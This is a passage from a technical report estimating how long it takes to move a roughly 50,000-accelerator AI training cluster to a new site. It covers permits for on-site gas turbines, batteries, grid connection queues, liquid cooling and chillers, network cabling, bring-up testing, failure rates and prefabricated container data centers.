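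Air permits can also take time, though the delay varies greatly. In January 2025, Texas approved ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene 11 days after the application, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI applied for its Memphis permit only after its turbines had been running for six months. Local officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center said no such exemption exists for turbines, according to Fortune (2025). The county granted a permit for 15 of the turbines on July 2, 2025, about a year after the site opened.

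To qualify for Mississippi's exemption, the turbines had to be mobile and run for less than 12 months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, calling the site an unpermitted power plant. In a July 30 order, the state's environmental regulator, MDEQ, set a retirement date for each turbine and barred xAI from adding any after July 15. MDEQ let 13 turbines run past the original deadline, three of them for up to five extra months.

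By then, xAI had become part of Musk's company SpaceX. Memphis Flyer (2026) reports that the company promised to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. The state's permit board upheld the plant's permit in November 2026, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

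So the permit rules gave xAI a deadline but barely delayed the first power at either site. They might constrain a government's own project even less. In June 2026, the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that shutting off the cluster's power would threaten national security. If a state wants the computers running, machines and fuel are likely to be harder to obtain than permits.

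### Batteries for sudden changes in demand

Training puts an unusual strain on a power supply because thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, then many pause while they exchange results. They may also stop together to save a checkpoint or because one machine has failed. In a cluster this size, demand can rise or fall by tens of megawatts within about a second.

Gas turbines can't change their output as quickly as an AI cluster's demand can change. If demand suddenly drops, the turbine briefly produces too much power and speeds up, which raises the frequency of the current. If demand jumps, the turbine slows down and the frequency falls. Protective equipment may disconnect the generator when the frequency moves too far, and the whole cluster could then lose power. A large grid absorbs these swings more easily because it has many other generators and customers, but a utility may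 still object to the swings.

Batteries respond in a fraction of a second. They charge when the accelerators pause and discharge when the calculations resume, which steadies the load on the turbines. This takes a lot of power but little stored energy. If demand falls by 40 MW for two seconds, the battery must absorb 40 MW but stores only about 22 kilowatt-hours, less than half of what a typical electric car holds. Covering the loss of a 35 MW turbine for ten minutes, until a spare starts, takes about 5,800 kilowatt-hours.

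Ontiveros and colleagues identified Tesla Megapacks, which are large factory-built battery cabinets, near xAI's second cluster. Operators can also reduce swings in power demand with software that gives the chips meaningless calculations during pauses or raises their power gradually. These methods waste electricity or slow training, but they could let a cluster start before all its batteries arrive.

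### Waiting for the grid

A new grid connection usually takes longest because the owner needs both equipment and permission. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load, often after handling earlier applications, and may then have to build lines or enlarge a substation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list queues of one to three years for the United States as a whole, but up to seven years in Northern Virginia, where data centers already crowd the grid. They list queues of up to seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

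Choosing the right location can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection. France has identified four sites near power stations where it promises almost immediate connection. An owner can also offer to cut demand when the grid is under strain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that American and European grids could support another 110 gigawatts of data centers if the new centers reduced their draw 1 percent of the time. Training suits this arrangement fairly well, since an operator can save a checkpoint and pause.

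Governments can also move projects up the queue. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and the US government can use the Defense Production Act to give chosen customers priority for scarce equipment. A state that treated the relocation as urgent could take a transformer meant for someone else, and might get a connection in months if a suitable line already ran past the site. If the site needed a new high-voltage line, construction alone could still take years.

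## Cooling the relocated racks

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, so a site that supplies 92 MW to the reference cluster's racks must also remove about 92 MW of heat. A building can easily have enough power but lack adequate cooling. Old factories, bitcoin mines and many working data centers don't have the pipes and outdoor equipment that NVL72 racks need.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

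A cold plate, a copper block with very fine channels inside, sits on each accelerator. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up heat and returns through the rack's manifold to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU has pumps and a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. The building loop carries the heat to outdoor coolers, which release it into the air.

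The loops are separate partly because the coolant in the racks has to be much cleaner than the coolant on the building side. *Guidelines for Deployment of Single Phase Technology Cooling System* (2025), by the cooling equipment maker Vertiv, allows building-side filters as coarse as 500 microns. The passages in a cold plate are only 25 to 50 microns wide, according to Vertiv's *The circulatory system of the AI factory*.

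The position of the CDU affects how much work the new site needs. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), a tour sponsored by Supermicro, describes racks that each have a CDU at the bottom. Each rack keeps its clean loop when it moves, so the new hall only has to supply building water. Other designs share a large CDU among many racks. Bontigui and colleagues describe a 2 MW unit that arrives on a steel frame and needs only two loop connections and a power feed. The reference cluster would need about 40 of these, plus spares, for the 80 MW of heat that its liquid carries.

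### How much coolant the racks need

The required flow follows from a simple formula:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree, which for water is 4.19 kilojoules. If water removed all of a rack's heat and warmed by 10°C on the way through, the flow would be:

132 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ/kg°C × 10°C) = 3.15 kg per second, or about 190 liters a minute

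Air carries off 17 kW of that heat, so the liquid must remove 115 kW, which takes about 165 liters a minute. QCT (2025), a server maker, lists a flow of up to 130 liters a minute, which implies that the liquid warms by about 13°C instead. Davis (2026), in *Coolant distribution units can complicate commissioning*, gives a recommended test standard of 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, or about 173 liters a minute for this rack. PG25 carries slightly less heat per liter than pure water, so it needs a little more flow.

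At 165 liters a minute per rack, the whole cluster needs about 115,000 liters a minute. The liquid recirculates, so the site doesn't consume it, but the pipes and pumps must handle that flow.

### Why an air-cooled hall can't simply take the racks

Removing 132 kW of heat from each rack with air that warms by 10°C would take about 11 cubic meters of air per second, roughly 3,500 times the volume of water needed for the same heat and temperature rise. The accelerators in an NVL72 also have cold plates in place of the large metal fins that air cooling requires, so they can't run without liquid coolant. Even the 17 kW that the rack gives off to the air is too much for many older halls, which can remove only about 10 kW per rack.

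One workaround is a liquid-to-air unit, a cabinet with a radiator and fans that moves heat from the coolant into the hall. Supermicro offers 180 kW and 240 kW versions that need no building water. QCT's version removes 75 kW when the coolant is 10°C warmer than the hall. Removing 115 kW would require a difference of roughly 15°C, so the hall would have to stay below about 30°C to keep the coolant within the rack's 45°C limit.

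These units save the owner from laying pipes, but the hall's air conditioning still has to remove all 132 kW. In a hall with 10 kW of cooling per rack position, each NVL72 would use the cooling allotted to 13 positions, and the reference cluster would use that of about 9,200. This could work for a few dozen racks in a partly empty hall, but housing the whole cluster would require emptying a very large data center.

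xAI took the opposite approach in its first Memphis cluster. Kennedy reports that each rack there has a radiator in its rear door, which moves heat from the exhaust air into the building's water. This lets the hall do without massive air handlers, but it requires even more water pipes.

### Installing and cleaning the pipes

If the new site has no suitable cooling loops, installing the pipework will probably take longer than any other installation step. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that mechanical and electrical work inside a conventionally built hall takes about 5.5 months. Adding only the cooling should take less time, especially if the pipe sections arrive prefabricated, but pipefitters are scarce.

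Once the pipes are in place, the crew has to test and clean them before connecting any racks:

| Step | Likely duration |
|---|---|
| Pressure test and leak repairs | 1 to 2 days |
| Circulate detergent | 1 to 2 days |
| Flush through increasingly fine filters | Several hours to 1 day |
| Treat welded steel with acid, then rinse | Less than 1 day |
| Drain, fill with coolant and test its chemistry | 1 to 2 days |
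| Circulate the final coolant | 1 week |

The first and fifth durations are rough estimates. The time for detergent, which removes grease and scale from the pipe walls, comes from Tetra Tech's *John Herboth Discusses Challenges in Commissioning Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers*, an interview with a commissioning engineer. Herboth also recommends running the CDU pumps without racks for the final week so that the crew can see whether the filters stay clear.

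The filtering and acid times come from *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, Yaroch and Miller's draft for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. Crews start with a 50-micron filter and work down to 5 microns. Two hours per filter size is enough if all the liquid passes through the filter, but a side filter that takes only part of the flow may need 24 hours. The acid treatment, which restores steel's corrosion resistance after welding, takes 30 to 60 minutes.

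The sequence therefore takes about two weeks if the pipes pass every test. Crews can clean several sections at once if they have enough pumps and filters. A loop that serves only one rack takes one to three days, according to *Commissioning a Liquid-Cooled AI Rack*, a guide from the hardware vendor RDP.

Engineers still disagree about the best flushing method. Yaroch and Miller set a minimum speed of 1.5 meters per second, while Herboth says the rack loop may need at least 3 to 6 meters per second, which can require a separate pumping rig. Vertiv discourages detergents unless the coolant supplier approves them.

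### What goes wrong when crews rush

Dirt is the biggest danger because it can block the cold plates. Vertiv warns that one piece of construction debris or a pocket of trapped air can make a server overheat and shut down. Herboth says blockages could ruin servers worth millions of dollars. Installing pipes in a dusty building can also make flushing take much longer because of the extra dirt.

Walicki (2026) says in *How to build reliable liquid cooling systems* that water left standing after the pressure test lets microbes grow. Yaroch and Miller therefore call for filling the pipes with coolant within 24 hours of the final flush, or otherwise filling them with nitrogen. They add that leftover detergent can make the coolant foam, and leftover biocide can weaken the coolant's protection against corrosion. The crew also needs somewhere to send the dirty flush water, which may require treatment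 or off-site disposal.

Testing the system under load requires liquid-cooled load banks, which are heaters that simulate the heat from computers. Davis says they aren't yet widely available. Rented ones may contain dirt from their previous use, so Vertiv recommends keeping their liquid separate from the clean loop.

Davis says companies training frontier models are the most likely to install CDUs without full factory tests, or to test a few units and assume the rest will perform the same way. A government in a hurry could go further by skipping the week of circulation and putting a filter at the inlet of every rack. Vertiv lists such filters as an option but says they are unusual because of their cost and complexity. Skipping circulation would save about a week but raise the risk of damaged racks, so it makes little sense if the site is still waiting for electricity.

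### Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers

A chiller is a large refrigerator that can make water colder than the outdoor air. A dry cooler only blows outdoor air over water pipes, so the water stays somewhat warmer than the air. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water to cool the rest.

| | Chiller | Dry cooler | Cooling tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable climate | Almost any | Cool to warm, depending on the rack's limit | Best in dry air |
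| Water use | Near zero if air-cooled | Near zero | About 2.5 million liters a day for 92 MW |
| Likely wait | Days to weeks from stock or a rental fleet; perhaps 6 to 12 months or more if new | Several months | Several months |

Cooling towers need 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A site without a large water supply can't use them.

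The waits for chillers are less certain. ServiceMag's *Carrier Residential Sales Crater 38% in Q4 as Data-Center Orders Surge 400%* describes multi-year order books at the makers of large chillers. HVACR Trends reports that Trane, one of those makers, had a record $12.1 billion of unfilled orders in mid-2026, up 70 percent in a year and equal to almost two quarters of revenue. Trane also sells many other products, so its backlog supports only a rough guess that large chillers take six months to a year or more. Smaller orders can arrive much faster. In May, CFM Distributors told buyers in *Factory Lead Times · Commercial & Applied* (2026) that some air-cooled chillers might be available from stock within days.

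For the other two types, the best evidence comes from satellite images of xAI's sites. *Colossus 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, reports that work on one large dry-cooling array began after October 2025. The array looked almost complete in mid-January and was running by early April. At xAI's older site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records new cooling towers in September 2025 and no working chillers by the following February. Neither period includes the time between ordering the equipment and its arrival.

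### Warmer water and fewer chillers

Racks that accept warm coolant can often do without chillers. QCT gives the GB200 rack's coolant limit as 45°C. Davis says the gap between the building water and the rack coolant is now often 3 to 4°C, so the building water can be about 41°C. A dry cooler that can bring water to within 6°C of the outdoor air can therefore cool the racks until the air reaches about 35°C. Racks that needed 20°C coolant would require a chiller whenever the air was warmer than about 10°C.

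NVIDIA now promotes sites designed around 45°C supply water and says dry coolers can handle the heat for much of the year. Sites in hot climates such as the Gulf's would still need extra cooling in summer. Bontigui and colleagues note that hundreds of outdoor units can draw in one another's exhaust, so the local air can also be hotter than forecast. A fine water mist can cool the incoming air on hot days, and SemiAnalysis says some coolers at xAI's second site use this method.

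The reference cluster still needs some chillers in warm weather, because 12 MW of its heat goes into the hall's air, which has to stay cooler than the coolant. Cooling that air takes only six to eight large chillers, compared with around 50 for the whole load. Running fewer chillers also saves electricity. ASHRAE, the professional society for cooling engineers, says integrated liquid-cooled sites can reach an overhead factor of about 1.10, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. This cluster would draw a total of 101 MW at a factor of 1.10 and 128 MW at 1.4.

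### Rented chillers in Memphis

xAI avoided the wait for new equipment at its first Memphis site by renting. R&D World reports that Musk's team leased a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 139 MW of computing load by early September 2024. If the rented chillers cooled all of it, the national fleet was then about 550 MW, and the reference cluster would have needed about a sixth of it. This is a crude estimate, and the fleet may have grown since, along with the number of companies competing for it.

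Trane (2026) rents air-cooled chillers of up to 2 MW, as well as pumps, heat exchangers and liquid load banks. Cooling the reference cluster would take 46 of the 2 MW chillers at full capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at xAI's second site, with a combined capacity of about 200 MW, or 1.7 MW each. The cluster would need about 55 chillers of that size.

Like xAI's turbines, the chillers at the first site were temporary. xAI may have lost some computing time while replacing them, since Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable load fell from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025, when the company was removing chillers and adding cooling towers. The load recovered by November.

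### When cooling sets the date

The delay depends mostly on what the destination already has:

| Cooling at the new site | Likely time until it is ready |
|---|---|
| Suitable liquid cooling with spare capacity | Days |
| Large air-cooled data center, emptied, with liquid-to-air units available | Weeks |
| No suitable cooling; rented chillers | 2 to 4 months |
| No suitable cooling; new equipment | 6 to 12 months or more |

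The estimate for rented chillers assumes that crews and pipe are available. xAI's first site is some evidence for the estimate. Epoch AI dates the start of construction there to late April 2024, and xAI had 139 MW of computing load there a little over four months later.

A site waiting two or three years for a grid connection has plenty of time to install cooling. Cooling is more likely to delay the move where power is already available, as in a bitcoin mine or an air-cooled data center. It can also delay the move if rented turbines arrive within two or three months but the owner has to order new chillers.

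xAI's second site has been on both sides of this line. Ontiveros and colleagues counted the 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, five and a half months after xAI bought the warehouse. On September 8, Epoch AI could see that the gas turbines still weren't fully connected, so the site was waiting for power. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had enough power for about 900 MW of computing but enough cooling for only about 850 MW. It expects the gap to widen to about 110 MW by February 2027, more than the reference cluster's entire load, unless xAI brings in mobile coolers again.

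## Reconnecting the network and restarting the cluster

Once the 695 racks have power and coolant, each can run, but only as a separate computer. A training job needs them all on one network, and most of the old network is cable running through the old building. Crews have to install a new network, and engineers then have to find every machine and cable that doesn't work. This takes a few weeks if the owner installed the new network before the racks arrived, but it can take many months if nobody has designed it yet.

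### Copper inside the racks, fiber between them

The copper links inside each rack are the fastest in the cluster and also the easiest to move. NVIDIA builds them into cartridges that the trays plug into from the front, so even if a crew has removed the trays, it can reconnect the links by pushing each tray back into its slot. At this speed, copper reaches about one meter, according to Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), a presentation at a chip designers' conference. In remarks quoted by SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA's chief executive said that optical parts would have used 20 kilowatts per rack for the same job.

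Traffic between racks mostly travels over optical fiber. Each end of a fiber link needs a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. *Practical Considerations for Designing a Future-Ready AI Data Center*, a guide from the cabling manufacturer CommScope, counts 72 fiber links per NVL72 rack for traffic between accelerators and another 36 for storage and general data. Crews have to reconnect all of these and the much larger number of links between switches.

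### Three tiers of switches

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, describes a data center switch with 64 ports, each carrying 800 gigabits per second. A single switch has far too few ports to connect 50,000 accelerators directly, so engineers arrange switches in tiers.

Each first-tier switch uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links up to the second tier. Each second-tier switch also has 32 links down and 32 up. Thirty-two switches from each of these tiers form a group that serves 1,024 accelerators. Third-tier switches join the groups, each using its 64 ports to connect up to 64 of them. The largest such network can serve 65,536 accelerators, so the reference cluster fits, using 49 groups.

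If the network has the same capacity at every tier, each accelerator needs one link's worth of capacity at each of the three levels:

50,040 × 3 = about 150,000 links

With a transceiver at each end of each link, the network needs up to 300,000 optical modules. The number is often lower because some modules serve two links and copper can cover the shortest distances. The network also needs about 3,900 switches.

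Owners can use fewer parts by giving the network's top tier less capacity, which engineers call oversubscription. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a network in which the links between large zones have 2.8 times less capacity than the links within them. At the same ratio, the reference cluster would need about 32,000 fewer links.

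OpenAI instead removes a tier of switches. It splits each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections, one to each of eight parallel networks. A 64-port switch can then serve 512 of these smaller connections, so two tiers can connect about 131,000 accelerators. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this design needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that the company uses the design in all its largest GB200 clusters.

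| Network for the reference cluster | Full-speed links, or equivalent | Optical modules, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, full capacity | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Three tiers, top tier cut by 2.8 | 118,000 | 236,000 |
| Two tiers, parallel networks | 100,000 | 200,000 |

An owner can switch to two tiers during a move only if the network cards in the racks can spread one transfer over many paths. These counts leave out the 25,000 links from the racks to the storage and general data networks.

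### How long the cabling takes

Cabling rates are hard to find. Andersen's *AI GPU deployment services*, a contractor's sales page, describes a job for an unnamed client that involved 256 servers in 32 racks. Andersen's workers installed more than 8,500 fiber cables and finished three days before an 18-day deadline. If the cabling took all 15 days, they installed about 570 cables a day. At that rate, 150,000 links would take one such crew about 265 days, or 20 crews about 13 days.

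Andersen's crew, whose size the company doesn't give, also mounted the servers and tested and labeled the fiber, so cabling alone may have gone faster. But a link that passes through patch panels (boards of sockets where cables meet) can need several cables. The contractor Introl says two people can install one rack's fiber in 2.8 hours, which implies a much faster rate. A hundred pairs working at that speed could connect 150,000 links in about four days, but that is probably too optimistic for the upper tiers, where cables have to cross the hall. Two to four weeks seems a reasonable allowance for the whole network, though two weeks would require about 20 crews.

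Small delays matter at this scale. Mogul and Wilkes, two engineers at Google, write in *Physical Deployability Matters* (2023) that five extra minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week. Five extra minutes on each of 150,000 links is 12,500 hours of work, or about eight working days for 200 people. Adding workers helps only up to a point because they get in each other's way. Mogul and Wilkes cite savings of weeks from using pre-made cable bundles.

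Doing most of the cabling before the racks arrive saves the most time. *RNG* (2026), a paper on data center network design, describes crews preparing a room with patch panels and the trunk cables that run between rooms. Cabling done after the racks arrive is slower and riskier. ICT Today (2026), a cabling trade magazine, suggests putting a patch panel at the top of each rack, so that workers can roll the rack into place and connect it to trunks that are already there. CommScope warns that an accelerator rack usually has only one or two shelf spaces for panels.

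Preparing the network this way requires a second set of switches. If the owner reuses the old ones, crews can't finish the upper tiers until the old cluster has shut down and the switches have arrived. If new switches and trunks are already in place, crews only have to connect about 75,000 links from the racks, including those for storage and general data. Two hundred people could do this in two or three days at Introl's rate.

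### Why a different building needs a different network

Many of the old cables may be the wrong length for the new site. NVIDIA's cable-planning guide, *Considerations*, bases cable lengths on the floor plan and rack layout. At xAI's first Memphis site, Kennedy saw fiber that workers had cut to length and labeled for each run.

The transceivers may not suit the new layout either. The cheaper type reaches about 50 meters (Patel and Nishball, *100,000 H100 Clusters*, 2024), while types that reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much. The short reach is a particular problem in an old air-cooled hall, where each NVL72 would use the cooling meant for 13 rack positions. The owner would have to spread the racks out, which would make many links too long for the old transceivers.

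Meta used to avoid much of this work by repeating a few standard floor plans. *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026) says the company now takes space and power wherever it can find them, so each unusual building needs its own design. Engineers working by hand took months to place the equipment and allocate the fiber, then weeks to revise the plan if a requirement changed. New software produces the initial plan in days, but it handles only about 70 percent of Meta's fiber projects and doesn't yet cover complex migrations where existing equipment and fiber limit what can move.

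Meta starts this design 12 to 18 months before a site carries production traffic, partly because some fiber takes a long time to arrive. A relocation team could work faster by accepting an inefficient layout or buying whatever fiber is in stock, but it couldn't start until it knew which building it was moving to.

Engineers also have to change the network's settings. For GB200 systems, NVIDIA uses a site file that lists the address ranges, time servers, each switch's routing number and each rack's position. If the new layout changes which rack connects to which switch, engineers have to update this file. Copying the old network exactly would avoid most of these changes, but the new building would need room for the same layout.

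Splitting the cluster among several buildings on a campus also affects the training software. Salpekar and colleagues report that messages to another building take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps the machines that exchange data most often close together.

### Storage and the connection to the outside

The site also needs storage machines and a separate network to reach them. For a system of 127 servers, NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 48 switches for accelerator traffic, 16 for storage and 16 for management. The management network lets engineers control machines that haven't started properly, so it has to work before anything else. Kennedy notes that large AI clusters have been replacing disks with flash storage, which should survive transport better because it has no moving parts.

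Training needs little outside fiber capacity for its scale, because most of the traffic stays inside the cluster and the outside connection is mainly for bringing in data. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, a 2024 account by the AI company Imbue of setting up a cluster of 4,088 H100 accelerators, describes a shared outside connection of about 10 gigabits per second that hundreds of machines could quickly overload. Imbue built storage inside the cluster so that the machines didn't all have to download the same files.

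At 10 gigabits per second, a petabyte of training data takes more than nine days to transfer. A 400-gigabit connection cuts that to less than six hours. A checkpoint, which holds the model's weights and other training state, is much smaller. Patel and Nishball put it at up to 10.8 terabytes for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, which would take less than two and a half hours even at 10 gigabits per second. An owner who trucks the storage machines to the new site can start with a modest connection. Serving millions of users, or training jointly with a distant site, would need far more bandwidth.

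### From power-on to a trial run

Bring-up starts with single machines and moves to progressively larger groups, because a fault is much easier to find in one machine than in a job that uses thousands. The durations below are rough estimates for the reference cluster and assume experienced staff and plenty of spare parts.

| Step | What engineers check | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | Which machines start and report all their parts | 1 to 2 days |
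| Firmware and software | Whether all machines run matching versions | 1 to 2 days |
| Single-machine tests | Whether each machine can calculate at full speed | 1 to 3 days |
| Link tests | Whether each cable goes to the right port and carries data reliably | 3 to 7 days |
| Collective-communication tests | Whether large groups can exchange results without stalling | 1 to 3 days |
| Burn-in | Which parts fail under sustained heavy load | 2 to 4 days |
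| Trial training run | Whether a real job runs correctly and at the expected speed | 2 to 4 days |

Imbue's cluster had problems at almost every step. About 10 percent of its 511 servers failed to boot because of miswired cables, broken power supplies, bad drives and cards that weren't detected. At the same rate, an NVL72 cluster with 12,510 compute trays would have about 1,250 to fix. If each took one technician four hours, 100 technicians would need about six eight-hour days.

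Software problems also caused delays. The clocks on some of Imbue's machines were so wrong that security checks blocked the installation of new packages. Later, all the machines tried to download software at once and ran short of bandwidth. Engineers automate much of this work. One NVIDIA tool, for example, updates the firmware in both the computers and the cable transceivers.

Many servers started normally but failed under real workloads. Technicians fixed most of the accelerator errors by removing and reinserting the cards, which meant sliding a 200-pound server out of its rack each time. They also had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of the servers. Imbue thinks maintenance work had jostled the cables, and a long truck journey could presumably do the same.

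The network had worse problems. Its top tier followed a faulty design that split the cluster into eight separate networks, so crews had to rewire it. Gaps between switches then let hot air flow back to the front, and temperature readings at many ports exceeded 70°C before the ports carried any data. Other links flapped, meaning they kept dropping out and coming back. These faults appeared only under load, so Imbue wrote a program to push as much data as possible through all 10,000 links at once. Some switches crashed, and engineers disabled any port that failed the test and sent it for repair.

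Automated checks can catch wiring mistakes sooner. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cable Validation* describes software that checks how each host is connected. Even very good cabling has some faults. Andersen reports that 99.2 percent of its fibers passed their first test. At that rate, about 1,200 of the reference cluster's 150,000 links would fail the first test.

In the next tests, groups of machines combine their results as they would in training. A single slow machine can hold up all the others, and Imbue's version of this test could take 12 to 24 hours to detect a stall. To find faulty machines, Imbue's engineers split a failing group of 48 into small groups, then split it again a different way, and checked which small groups failed each time.

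A trial run can uncover further faults. On some of Imbue's servers, the voltage became unstable only when the accelerators, network cards, processors and drives were all busy, which rarely happened outside real training. Imbue ran jobs on 100 to 200 machines while technicians were still repairing the network, then gradually expanded the set of machines it trusted.

### Failures continue after the restart

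A cluster this size never works perfectly for long, at its old site or its new one. While training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 accelerators, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, the interruptions at 50,040 would be:

419 ÷ 54 × (50,040 ÷ 16,384) = about 24 a day, or one an hour

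Salpekar and colleagues give newer but inconsistent figures. A recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They also estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators, nearly three times as many as the smaller job's rate would predict.

| Source of the rate | Accelerators | Reported rate | Same rate at 50,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | One every 61 minutes |
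| Meta's newer job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | One every 100 minutes |
| Meta's estimate | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | One every 36 minutes |

So one interruption an hour is still a fair estimate, but it is based on servers with eight accelerators each. Patel and Nishball warned in 2024 that one failed accelerator or optical module could stop all 72 accelerators in an NVL72.

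Estimates of network failures vary even more. Patel and Nishball assume that each link from an accelerator to its first switch lasts five years on average, which would mean about 830 failures a month in the reference cluster. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057 percent, which would mean fewer than 30 failures a month for the same number of links. Meta's records fit the lower figure better, since switches and cables caused only 5.3 percent of the interruptions in the newer job, compared with 22.9 percent for faulty accelerator memory.

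Many interruptions don't require repairs. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance's finding that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a smaller study in which restarts fixed 73 percent. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to 10 minutes at 100,000 accelerators. With one failure an hour, the reference cluster would lose about 17 percent of its time to stalls of that length, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. Meta reduced such losses by dividing the job into groups that can keep training while one group recovers. At 100,000 accelerators, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent.

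Newer networks also let a job continue through many cable faults. During an OpenAI job on 50,000 accelerators, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links. Araujo and colleagues report that the job slowed by about 25 percent for a minute, then recovered without a restart. OpenAI can leave many faulty links in service while technicians repair them. A relocated cluster with such a network could therefore start training before crews had fixed every link between switches, but each machine would need all its own network ports working at the start.

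New hardware tends to fail more often than hardware that has run for a while. Imbue's rule of thumb is that 3 percent of machines break every week in a cluster with the newest hardware, though a few bad machines cause most of the trouble. IBM reported 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of accelerators whose operators cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by addressing recurring faults.

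The owner of a relocated cluster has already found most of its defective parts. But all these rates come from clusters that stayed in one place, so they leave out damage from the move. Imbue recommends having 10 to 20 percent more machines than a job needs. If the owner of the reference cluster followed that advice, a job would use about 42,000 to 45,000 accelerators and could start while technicians were still working on the rest.

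### Three weeks or six months

In an article about two clusters it helped build for SoftBank in Japan, NVIDIA describes a hypothetical customer that cuts installation "from a typical 6+ months to just three weeks." The customer has about 8,000 accelerators and costs of $1 million a day, and saves up to $150 million. NVIDIA doesn't say how long SoftBank's 510 servers took to install, but it says limited power forced staff to do some tests during off-hours, and that they had to take network parts from the second cluster to keep the first on schedule.

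Three weeks is still plausible for a prepared site. The steps in the bring-up table add up to 11 to 25 days, and work on the first racks can begin while others are still in transit. Lockwood reports that xAI's first Memphis cluster began training 19 days after its first rack arrived. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators needs several times as many technicians and spare parts as one of 8,000, but much of the testing can run in parallel.

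| Network at the new site | Likely time from the last rack's arrival to large-scale training |
|---|---|
| Installed and tested, with storage ready | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Designed, with all parts on hand but not installed | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Not designed or ordered | Several months, perhaps more than a year |

The longest of these delays may not add to the total time if the site is still waiting for power, because engineers can design the network and order fiber in the meantime. At a site that already has power and cooling, the network could determine when the cluster restarts. Even then, the owner may be able to run smaller jobs early, because a group of 1,024 accelerators can work on them once its own two tiers of switches are running, before the third is ready.

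## Prefabricated and containerized data centers

Electricians, pipefitters and cabling crews do most of the slow work at a new site by hand. A factory can do much of it in advance and ship finished units for the crews to connect. NVIDIA says its new container design cuts deployment from six months to as little as 14 days, and other suppliers make similar claims. Building a site this way still usually takes a year or more. The fastest claims leave out the groundwork, the wait for a factory slot or the final tests.

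### From skids to shipping containers

Prefabricated products differ mainly in how much the factory finishes. Bontigui and colleagues define a skid as a group of components, such as pumps and a heat exchanger, on an open frame. A module is a skid with walls and a roof, for example a complete electrical room. A container is a module the size of a standard shipping container. A prefabricated block consists of several modules that crews join on site, and it replaces most of a conventional building.

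Skids and small modules usually supply only power or cooling, so they need a building for the computers. Containers and blocks can also hold the computers. All of them need level ground, foundations, an electricity supply and a network connection.

The containerized data center is about 20 years old. In 2006, the computer maker Sun Microsystems presented Project Blackbox, a data center in a 20-foot shipping container. Google revealed in 2009 that it had been running a data center made of 45 containers since 2005. Each container held up to 1,160 servers and drew about 250 kW, slightly less than two NVL72 racks draw.

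Containers have since sold mainly to buyers who need a small data center quickly, often at a factory or a remote site. Bontigui and colleagues say the main limitation of containers is density, because the box fixes the layout. Rack-scale systems reduce this problem, since seven NVL72 racks fit 504 accelerators in a small space.

Prefabrication has spread much further in ordinary construction. The same researchers track more than 61 gigawatts of data center capacity that uses some form of it, at over 1,000 sites. A major reason is the shortage of skilled workers. The developer Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract workers to its site in Abilene, Texas, where more than 9,000 people worked at its peak.

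### What the containers hold

NVIDIA announced the DSX POD in October 2026 as a reference design, a set of specifications that other companies build from. ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes a container with seven racks of the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 model, plus their network, cooling and electrical equipment. NVIDIA has 17 partners for the design, including Dell, HPE, Schneider Electric and Vertiv. Foxconn will make the first containers in Houston, according to NVIDIA. Deliveries start in early 2027, so the 14-day deployment time is still a forecast.

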